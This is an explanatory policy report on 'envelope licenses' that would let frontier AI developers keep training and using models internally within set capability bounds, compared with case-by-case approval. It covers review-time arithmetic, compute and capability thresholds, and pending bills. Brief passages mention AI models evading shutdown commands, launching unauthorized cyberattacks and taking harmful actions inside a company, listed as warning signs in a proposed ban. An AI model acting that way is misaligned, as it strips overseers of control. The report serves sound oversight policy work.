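# AI licenses that authorize development within set capability bounds, compared with case-by-case review

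## What an envelope license is and where the idea comes from

An envelope license is a proposed government permit for companies that develop frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). It would allow a company to keep training new models and using them in-house without asking again each time, as long as every model stays within limits written into the license. If a model crossed a limit, the company would have to stop. The usual alternative in debates on AI licensing is case-by-case review, in which each new model or training run needs its own approval before it goes ahead.

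Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the American company Anthropic built in early 2026, shows why the difference matters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, early signs in training pointed to very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before opening an early version to wide use among its own staff on February 24. In testing, the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* attributes these skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior.

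Anthropic published the system card on April 7, six weeks after it began using the model internally. Outside testers, including government organizations, had also evaluated the model, but Anthropic itself decided to start using it internally and to withhold it from general release. Even this much outside access is fairly new. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that, until recently, governments learned of new frontier models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice.

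### The stages of development

A developer first needs thousands of specialized chips in a data center, which it owns or rents. In pre-training, the model starts as a structure of random numbers, and the computers adjust those numbers as the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, the developer trains the model further to make it a useful assistant that behaves as intended. Developers save copies of the model along the way ("snapshots" or "checkpoints") and test some of them. In internal deployment, the company uses the model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Finally, the developer may release the model to selected customers or to everyone.

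In practice, staff may use an early version of a model while training continues, and what they learn goes into the next version. Here, "internal iteration" means this cycle of training, testing and using successive versions before any release.

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides AI development into hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could require a license at each stage. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for its data centers, while OpenAI would need one license to train a model there and another to deploy it. A government could also issue a single license before development begins, with duties that continue through to deployment.

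The choice of stage matters a great deal. A permit for general release would not have applied to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, because Anthropic offered the model only to partners that maintain important software infrastructure. A permit for the training run would require a regulator to decide before anyone knew what the model could do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a basic difficulty of the field, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and developers can fail to notice them. Since training can take several months, the paper suggests that companies run assessments partway through. A permit for internal deployment would fit the events of February 24 most closely, but under case-by-case review the developer would need a new one for each version it wanted to use.

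### Four kinds of rule

Rules for frontier AI differ in how much permission they require in advance. The table orders them from least to most restrictive.

| Kind of rule | Permission needed before the next model | What happens when a model gains a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | None | The developer reports what the law asks for and decides for itself what to do |
| Envelope license | One permit covers all models inside the bounds | Work goes on inside the bounds and stops when a test shows that a model has reached a set level |
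| Case-by-case review | A separate approval for each model or training run | The regulator weighs the ability when it decides on that model |
| Prohibition | No permission is available above a stated level | The developer may not build or keep such a model |

Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* is a clear example of the disclosure approach. Large developers would have to publish how they evaluate and reduce severe risks, but development itself would remain unregulated, and people who were harmed would seek compensation through the courts.

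Case-by-case review of AI has precedents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the term "approval regulation" for a system in which a government must approve a product's development, production and marketing. Under such a system, an AI developer would have to argue before development starts that its model will be safe to release, and regulators would stay involved at every later stage. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is narrower. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require government testing of every model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before the model reached the market. Each model would still be reviewed, but only before market release, when a company may already have been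 using it for some time.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a prohibition regime in which states ban training runs above a computing threshold, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, and track the production of new chips. People could keep using existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous.

An envelope license can amount to case-by-case review or to a disclosure requirement, depending on where its capability bounds are set. If the bounds leave no room for growth, every more capable model needs a new approval, as it would under case-by-case review. If they are so high that no model ever reaches them, the developer only files test results, which is disclosure.

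### The five parts of the license

To define those terms with an invented example, suppose that a regulator measures capability by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate (here, 50%), measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The developer's best current model has a time horizon of two hours. The regulator does not want any model to pass 16 hours without a new approval, so 16 hours is the danger line.

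The first part of the license is its bounds, the limits written into it. The example has one, on measured capability, but a license could also limit computing power or the uses of a model, or set a minimum standard for the developer's safeguards. The second part is the width, which is how far capability may grow from the starting point before it reaches a bound. In the example, the width is three doublings, from two hours to 16. If the chosen measure doubled every four months (its doubling time), the developer could work for about a year before reaching the bound.

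The next part is the test, which measures a model's capabilities. Tests are periodic and can understate those capabilities, so the regulator sets a halt line below the danger line, for example at 12 hours. The halt is the duty to stop when a result reaches that line. A license must specify whether only the training run stops or internal use of the model does too. The last part is the restart review, in which the regulator decides whether work may resume and under what new bounds.

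Under an envelope license, the regulator still judges individual cases, but only when it first grants the license and after a halt. Versions developed in between go ahead without that review. This makes the process faster, but it also creates risk, because the public then depends on bounds chosen in advance and on tests being carried out properly.

### Licensing proposals since 2023

The idea has two sources. The older one, on the regulatory side, is the call for licensing that gathered strength in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, who came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, considered a license to deploy a frontier model widely and "potentially" a license to develop one. Their case for a development license rests on what can happen before release. Thieves can steal a model or insiders can leak it. Companies use models internally and have paid workers test them, which blurs the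 line between development and deployment. Some models may never reach the public because the developer uses them to make other products to sell. A regulator with a view of development would also learn sooner when its rules needed changing.

The paper contains several parts of an envelope license, though it does not propose one. Its examples of stricter standards for frontier models include avoiding large jumps in capability between generations, which is close to a limit on width. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities during training as well as after it. It also says that if a model poses severe risks that the developer cannot reduce with enough confidence, further experiments "could be subject to regulatory approval", a forerunner of the restart review. The paper cites experimental aircraft as a precedent for permits at the development stage, since in the United States they need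 a special certificate and fly under special restrictions.

The paper supported licensing, but only for the highest-risk activities, and cautioned that requiring a license for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It also warned that early rules could become fixed before the science matured, that incumbents could gain an advantage over smaller firms, and that heavy requirements could hamper safety research. An envelope license partly addresses these concerns because developers don't have to apply repeatedly. But it relies more on tests than an ordinary permit does, and it doesn't solve the problem that those tests are immature.

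Smith went further and proposed making licenses for development and deployment conditional on verified evaluations at regular intervals throughout training, before deployment and afterwards. Combined with his option of a single license from the outset, this amounts to a standing permit with periodic tests. It still lacks a stated level of capability at which the permission ends.

### Thresholds in the developers' own frameworks

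The idea of tying controls to capability thresholds comes from AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework in which reaching a threshold triggers stronger security and deployment controls, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment", in which the developer takes a defined step if a model reaches a defined capability. Unlike the licensing proposals, these thresholds are already in use. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold.

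For some companies, the defined step has included stopping development. According to a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology outpaced their ability to operate it safely, while Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling" of new models or delay their deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Amazon commits only to not deploying a model above a threshold without safeguards, not to pausing development, and that it leaves unclear whether "deployment" includes the company's own use.

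A framework of this kind looks much like an envelope license that a company has issued to itself and can amend. Anthropic amended its framework in February 2026. The earlier version required the company to determine whether each model needed the protections of a particular safety level. The new version keeps a list of thresholds but gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic also says that its decision against general release of Mythos Preview did not stem from the policy's requirements. A license would keep the if-then form of these frameworks but let a public authority set and change the thresholds.

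### A half-step toward pre-authorization

One proposal already includes a limited form of advance approval. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on advanced AI, proposes an American regulator with three types of license. A training license would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a compute license would cover large data centers, and an application license would cover products that developers build on a licensed model. The regulator would automatically approve a new submission for an application license if it were "substantially similar to existing licenses" and brought no significant increase in capability.

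This saves the regulator from judging near-identical products again and again, but it is far from an envelope license. The developer still has to file each submission. More importantly, the automatic route closes as soon as capability rises significantly, which leaves almost no room for growth, and it does not cover training runs, where new capability comes from. The same brief would also forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems, which would make much of the internal iteration that an envelope license is meant to allow illegal.

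### Positions at the end of 2026

Most current American proposals are either looser or stricter than an envelope license. On the looser side, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, wants light-touch rules and expects the president to veto anything heavier. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that the administration set up a voluntary process in June for sharing models with the government before release. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), combines testing, publication and outside evaluation with a court-ordered halt in extreme cases. The FRONTIER Act is similar; Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes it as a set of duties to publish, plan, report and submit to outside verification.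 Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that one of its sponsors is reworking it after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. On the stricter side, Representative Pramila Jayapal favors prior approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that her framework would charter AI companies for ten years at a time and require federal clearance of high-risk systems before release. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* goes furthest, outlawing superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a new agency had its review processes in place. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, but no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a law that authorizes frontier development in advance up to a stated bound and requires a halt there.

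## Why case-by-case review falls behind internal development

The case for an envelope license rests on the claim that if a regulator has to approve every model separately, the developer will have built several newer versions before the regulator finishes with the first. Whether that is true depends on what a review involves, how often a version needs one, and how fast capability grows during the review.

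### One review from start to finish

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design for case-by-case review that borrows from type certification, the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airplane designs. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would follow each frontier model from first plans to daily use, and the developer could not start a new phase until the agency had cleared the previous one.

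The developer first reports how much computing power it plans to use. If the total is below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the process normally ends there. Above that level, the agency usually appoints a board of independent experts and senior officials, and the developer applies for permission to train. The application describes the model's design, training data, schedule, safety measures, and the security of each data center. It must also forecast the model's test scores at checkpoints during training, with a tolerance range for each. The board checks all of this before the agency lets training begin.

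While the model trains, the agency and the developer write the test plan. The agency leads in listing the requirements the model must meet, and the developer designs experiments to show that it meets each one. Aviation requirements are very specific. For example, emergency lighting must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. An AI regulator would start without a comparable rulebook.

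Inspectors also compare the checkpoint scores with the forecasts. If a score falls outside its forecast range, the developer has to revise its later forecasts, and if the model seems likely to become much stronger than expected, the developer has to strengthen security to match. The board can pause training in extreme cases, for instance if a model matches the best existing systems when training is only a third complete.

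After training, the developer runs the planned experiments. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and can add its own. If the board then approves, the agency issues a document that lists the permitted uses, and every other use is illegal. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can offer more evidence, narrow the planned use or change the model. *Certified Safe* advises against changing the model, because even fine-tuning (further training with a narrower aim) would mean repeating a large sample of the tests.

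The design saves time because the test plan is developed during training and the developer submits results as they arrive. But it assumes that a developer releases a new generation of models every one to two years, an estimate based on releases between 2019 and 2024. It also assumes that a model eventually reaches a final version and doesn't change after that.

Internal use counts as deployment too. A model used only by trusted employees might face fewer requirements on bias, but it would still need approval. Under this design, Anthropic would have needed the agency's certificate before giving its staff access to Mythos Preview.

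### What works for drugs

Approval regulation suits some products better than others. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its main example. The FDA requires tests and can reject a drug based on the results. These two powers strengthen each other, because a firm that needs approval has good reason to test thoroughly and follow the regulator's methods.

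The FDA can work this way because it knows which molecule it is regulating, which firms are developing molecules, and roughly which harms to look for. For example, researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate its likelihood from trial data. A firm would also find it hard to run trials or sell a drug in secret, since hospitals, insurers and professional bodies are all involved.

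Frontier AI meets the conditions about firms fairly well. Few companies can afford to train such models, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large firms. *Certified Safe* also cites the small pool of models as a reason for optimism.

The conditions about the product are harder to meet. Carpenter and Ezell say the main mismatches include the difficulty of defining the regulated product and deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug molecule stays the same throughout its trials, but an AI model can receive more training, new tools or different instructions between tests, so the regulator may end up approving a version that the developer has stopped using.

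### The review-time arithmetic

If a new version needs review every I weeks and each review takes R weeks, then on average R/I reviews are under way at once, and the regulator needs that many teams. If capability doubles every T weeks and the developer keeps working during a review, capability grows by a factor of 2<sup>R/T</sup> before the review ends.

As an illustration, if a developer produces a new version every three weeks and each review takes one team 12 weeks, the regulator would need four teams to keep up. Version five would arrive just as the first team finished version one. With only two teams, the regulator would review fewer than nine of the 17 versions that arrive in a year, and the backlog would grow by one version every six weeks.

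METR, a research organization that measures time horizons, estimated in January 2026 that they double every 89 days, and later estimates by others are close to four months. Over a 12-week review, time horizons would grow about 1.6 times at a four-month doubling time and 1.9 times at 89 days. If the model under review had a time horizon of two hours, the developer's newest version would have a time horizon of three to four hours by the time the board decided.

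Hiring more review teams clears the backlog but doesn't shorten the wait for any one version. During internal development, staff use each version to help build the next. If they are not allowed to use a version until the regulator approves it, each cycle takes 15 weeks instead of three, and the developer completes three or four cycles a year instead of 17. The developer would then fall behind any competitor that did not have to wait.

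Review periods at established regulators give some idea of realistic values for R. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. The FDA also takes up to 30 days to review a firm's plans for a clinical trial. The table applies these periods to a developer with a new version every three weeks.

| Length of review | Teams needed | Growth during review, doubling every four months | Growth during review, doubling every 89 days |
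|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days (FDA, trial plans) | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 60 days (FDA, 1938 limit) | 3 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 weeks (illustrative) | 4 | 1.6 times | 1.9 times |
| 180 days (FDA, 1962 limit) | 9 | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |

The comparison with drugs could understate or overstate how long AI review would take. The FDA's deadlines leave out the trials themselves, and a single phase of trials can last from a few months to four years. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of this kind of regulation lies in the experiments before the decision. But AI tests don't require waiting for a patient's body to respond, and many run automatically and cost little to repeat once built.

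American practice in 2026 offers little guidance on how long a mandatory review would take. In June, President Trump set up a voluntary process by executive order. According to ExecutiveGov, it applies before public release, so a version that stays inside the company does not have to go through it. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release but includes measures on national security risks.

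### How quickly versions follow one another

Developers have sped up considerably since *Certified Safe* assumed one to two years between generations. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22. The two models belong to different product lines, and neither is a new generation in that sense, so the three-week gap doesn't show that capability jumps every three weeks. But a regulator reviewing each new model would have had two applications from one company in a month, not counting any versions Anthropic kept internal.

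AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which could shorten the gaps further. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". He also said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code. Anthropic has since estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier, though it used its own models for the ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the first goal, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction.

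All of these figures come from companies that benefit from reporting high numbers. Using AI to write a large share of code also doesn't speed up research by the same proportion, since people still choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them. Still, capability growth during a review is sensitive to any real speed-up. If automation cut the doubling time from four months to two, capability would grow by a factor of 2.6 during a 12-week review instead of 1.6.

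### Fixed assessment dates and changing systems

The arithmetic so far assumes that a regulator can count "versions", which Kwon and Casper give reasons to doubt. They examined how four sets of rules deal with internal deployment: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Hawley and Blumenthal's proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four work poorly for systems that keep changing between assessments.

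A product for customers needs some stability because other companies build on it, but an internal system doesn't. Its developer can train it further on the company's own code, connect it to other models or split it into variants for different jobs. Staff may use a form of the model that complies with any request, and may let it run code or launch training runs, which no outside customer could do. Each of these changes can add to the system's capabilities, and some involve no training.

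SB 53 and the RAISE Act address internal use more explicitly than the other rules. As Kwon and Casper read them in January 2026, both require large developers to send the state a confidential quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also review their published safety frameworks once a year. In between, each developer applies its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to require a new disclosure. Some duties begin when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines the word.

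Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a developer assesses in January. In February, staff fine-tune it daily, give it new tools and change how they work with it. By March the system may be considerably more capable, but if the developer considers each change minor, it doesn't have to report anything until the next quarterly summary. At the doubling times used above, capability would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2 in a quarter.

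The European code of practice ties reassessment to events instead of dates. A developer must update its report on a model when capabilities change materially, for example because the model has gained access to additional tools. This fits a changing system better, but the developer still judges what is material, and a long series of small changes may never qualify. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying would not cover a system used only inside the company.

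These rules mostly require reports and assessments, so they can't show how long approvals would take, but they do show how hard it is to say when a new approval would be due. If every daily round of fine-tuning in the example counted as a new version, a regulator with a 12-week review would need 84 teams to keep up. If none counted, one approval in January would cover a system that had changed substantially by March.

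The regulator would also have to know that a version exists. A public release attracts users, journalists and independent researchers, any of whom may notice a problem, but they don't see versions used only internally. New York's law requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the developers but not the systems they run. Case-by-case review of internal versions would therefore rely heavily on developers reporting them, unless the regulator had its own people on site.

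### The case for reviewing every model

Placing evaluators on site is also the best way to reduce delay. A review takes 12 weeks if the team starts only when the finished model arrives, but evaluators can do much of the work earlier. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear facilities, where they see monitoring data in real time. Evaluators embedded in an AI company could similarly have continuous access to models in training. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to accepting such evaluators from outside organizations, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

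If evaluators who had followed a model throughout its training needed only one more week to reach a decision, a single team could review a new version every three weeks with time to spare, and capability would grow by about 5% during the review. A week's delay in a three-week cycle would still matter, but far less than a 12-week delay. On these assumptions, most of the speed argument against case-by-case review would no longer apply.

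The assumptions are demanding, though. Evaluators can repeat an automated test in a day, but a new kind of ability may require a new experiment, and people have to design it and agree on what the result means. The company pledges also differ from a licensing power, because even an evaluator with full access can't withhold approval under them.

A regulator could also review fewer versions. *Certified Safe* already leaves out models below its computing threshold, and it would let developers fine-tune approved models against newly found threats without suspending their use. If a developer needed a new approval only when capability had doubled since the last one, a four-month doubling time would require a review about every 17 weeks, and one team could finish each 12-week review before the next began. With a doubling time of 89 days, one team would still be enough, but it would have only five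 days between reviews.

This arrangement is hard to tell apart from an envelope license that is one doubling wide. The more a regulator limits case-by-case review to large steps, the more it depends on the same tests and thresholds as an envelope license.

Repeated review has another advantage, which Carpenter and Ezell describe in the case of drugs. A pharmaceutical company earns most from its newest products, so it always has something it wants the regulator to approve soon, and it cooperates for that reason. An AI developer that needed a new approval every few weeks would have a similar reason to be open about problems. A developer with a license that covers the next year would have less to lose by not cooperating.

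Finally, some supporters of review want it to slow development. They see the 15-week cycle as a benefit because it gives governments and safety researchers time to catch up. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Associated Press that it "doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Certified Safe* also favors approval but seeks to minimize the regulatory burden, partly so that the United States and its allies keep their lead.

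Slower approvals may not slow capability gains to the same extent. If every version must wait 12 weeks for approval, a developer has a reason to submit fewer versions and make each one a bigger advance. That would work against the small steps between generations that Anderljung and colleagues favored. A regulator that wanted slower progress in small steps would have to limit the size of each step as well as approve it.

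### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is the clearest American example of prior approval at the development stage. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both went to committee.

The bill would begin with a pause lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet public. According to The Standard, the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the department's head would adjust every year. The pause would stop almost all internal iteration, including the small changes that existing state laws leave to the developer's judgment.

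A permission requirement would replace the pause. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and approval for each model before deploying it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The bill's computing threshold is a tenth of the one in *Certified Safe*, which no existing model had reached in 2024. The department would therefore have more models to review and, by the arithmetic above, would need more teams.

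Some systems could never win approval. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence to include systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so. Reviewers would thus have to judge what a model could be modified to do as well as what it can already do. The bill also bans systems with certain warning signs of superintelligence. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, these signs include the ability to evade shutdown commands, carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, help design weapons of mass destruction and improve itself recursively. The sponsors speak of halting "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" in their statement, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

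That last ban, on AI systems taking over the work of building new ones, would keep the developer's cycle closer to the pace of human researchers and give a human regulator a better chance of keeping up. The bill would therefore slow the developer, rather than speed up the review as embedded evaluators would. Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to operate.

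Critics such as Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, object that a ban on advances in AI would mean lost progress in medicine, science and productivity. Castro called such a ban "a profound mistake" in a statement from ITIF (2026). The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress where it was introduced. After the Democrats' victory in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original House sponsors, called for a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence to top the party's agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

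If the bill passed, its effect on internal development would depend largely on rules the department had yet to write. The department could treat every fine-tuned version as a new model and face the full backlog. It could also authorize a developer's whole program of work up to a stated level of capability, which would be very close to granting an envelope license.

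## What a license can put bounds on

An envelope license could put bounds on training compute, measured capability, estimated risk, internal use or safeguards. The table shows who can check each of these and how early.

| Bound on | Who can observe it | When the developer knows its value |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, the data center's owner, and a regulator that receives usage reports | Before training, from the plan for the run |
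| Measured capability | Evaluators with access to the model | During and after training |
| Estimated risk | Nobody directly, so experts estimate it | After capability tests, and then only roughly |
| Internal use | The developer, and inspectors who can read its logs | Before use begins, because the developer decides it |
| Safeguards | The developer, inspectors and security testers | Before training, though flaws may appear later |

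### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can work it out in advance from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, take 29 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

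Most laws that define frontier models do so by training compute, according to Third Way's *What are frontier AI models*. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though its officials can also designate a model below it because of its capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* explains that compute is an appealing measure because it gives a warning before anyone can test the model and is hard to hide. Auditors could receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip didn't return a solution in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditors would never see the content of the company's work.

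A compute bound is useful only if compute tracks capability. For several years it did so fairly well. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points to "scaling laws", statistical relationships that let regulators roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to pre-train it. But developers have since found other ways to improve their models.

OpenAI's GPT-5 shows that training compute can be a misleading measure of capability. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training. Earlier GPT models had each been about 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would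 have needed 10<sup>27</sup> operations of pre-training to continue the trend. A license that capped each training run at GPT-4.5's compute would have allowed OpenAI to train GPT-5 without a halt.

The estimate leaves out experiments before the final run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, because its spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A limit on a company's total development compute per year might therefore have covered growth that a limit on single runs missed.

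Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe further problems with limits on training compute. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 gives better answers with more computing time per question, so its abilities depend partly on how people run it. The much smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Training compute is also becoming harder to define. A rule would have to specify whether to count the compute used to generate training data, to repeat part of a run after a crash, or to try a technique that failed. Post-training once used about 1% of a model's training compute, but by 2025 industry observers put its share at 10 to 20%. Companies would have an incentive to count in whichever way kept them below the limit.

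A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes a *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its lead drafters expected to apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, conclude that compute should be used only as an initial filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny. In an envelope license, a compute limit could trigger an extra test or guard against a very large jump between tests.

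### Measured capabilities

A bound on capability is closer to what a regulator wants to control. The abilities that cause the most concern are attacking computer systems, helping people make biological or chemical weapons, and carrying out AI research without human help. Evaluators can test for these by giving the model tasks or by comparing how well people perform with and without the model. Either way, they need access from the developer and get no results until training is under way.

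OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical in cybersecurity. A developer with a one-year license issued in February and bounded at Critical for cybersecurity would therefore have reached the bound well before the license expired.

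Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not reached CB-2. Under a license, that judgment would determine whether work had to stop, and another evaluator might have read the same evidence differently.

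Developers also have thresholds for autonomous AI research, and *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) quotes several. One is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. In 2025, Anthropic considered it plausible that models with very effective scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organizes its work) were not far from this threshold; it has since amended its framework. Another is AI progress "substantially accelerating" compared with historical rates. A developer could confirm this only after progress had sped up, so it is a poor threshold for halting development.

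These levels are discrete, but setting the width of a license requires a continuous scale. With time horizons, a regulator can count how many doublings remain before the danger line. CB-1 and CB-2 have no such unit between them, so a developer could reach the higher level with little warning. A license could use a continuous scale for general ability and fixed levels for specific dangers, and require development to halt at whichever limit a model reaches first.

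Any test can have errors, and its result applies only to the setup that evaluators used. The same model may do better with more thinking time or better tools. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models, a very capable agent that knows nothing about dangerous biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass its own test, but the two together could pose a serious risk. Evaluators would therefore have to test the strongest combination of models and tools in the company, which takes more work than testing a single model.

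### Using risk to set capability bounds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, while one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable".

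In principle, it is better to limit risk than capability, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, what resources they have, and how well society can defend itself. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finally identify the level of ability at which the risk would become too high.

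Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1% chance per year that a model leads to a cyberattack costing over $1 billion that would not otherwise have happened. Experts estimate that ten criminal groups would obtain the model and attempt such an attack. To stay within the limit, the model must raise each group's chance of success by no more than about 0.1 percentage points, since ten times 0.1 is 1. Evaluators estimate which test result corresponds to a 0.1-point increase, and the regulator makes that result the danger line.

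The danger line depends heavily on the assumptions. If 100 groups made an attempt instead of ten, the model could raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. If safeguards kept nine of the ten groups away from the model, the limit for the remaining group would rise to one percentage point. For a model that stays inside the company, the main concerns would be theft, leaks and harmful actions by the model itself, so the estimate would depend largely on the company's security and supervision.

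Under this method, the regulator must state its assumptions openly and can set cyber and biological bounds at the same level of risk. When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was, which can lead to needlessly strict thresholds. Fixing an acceptable level of risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable.

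Instead of a capability threshold, a license could set a limit on estimated risk and require a halt when the estimate passed it. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce low estimates, which would be hard to disprove because the risks are so uncertain. They suggest using risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, a choice that companies currently make for themselves.

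### Risk tiers in the EU code of practice

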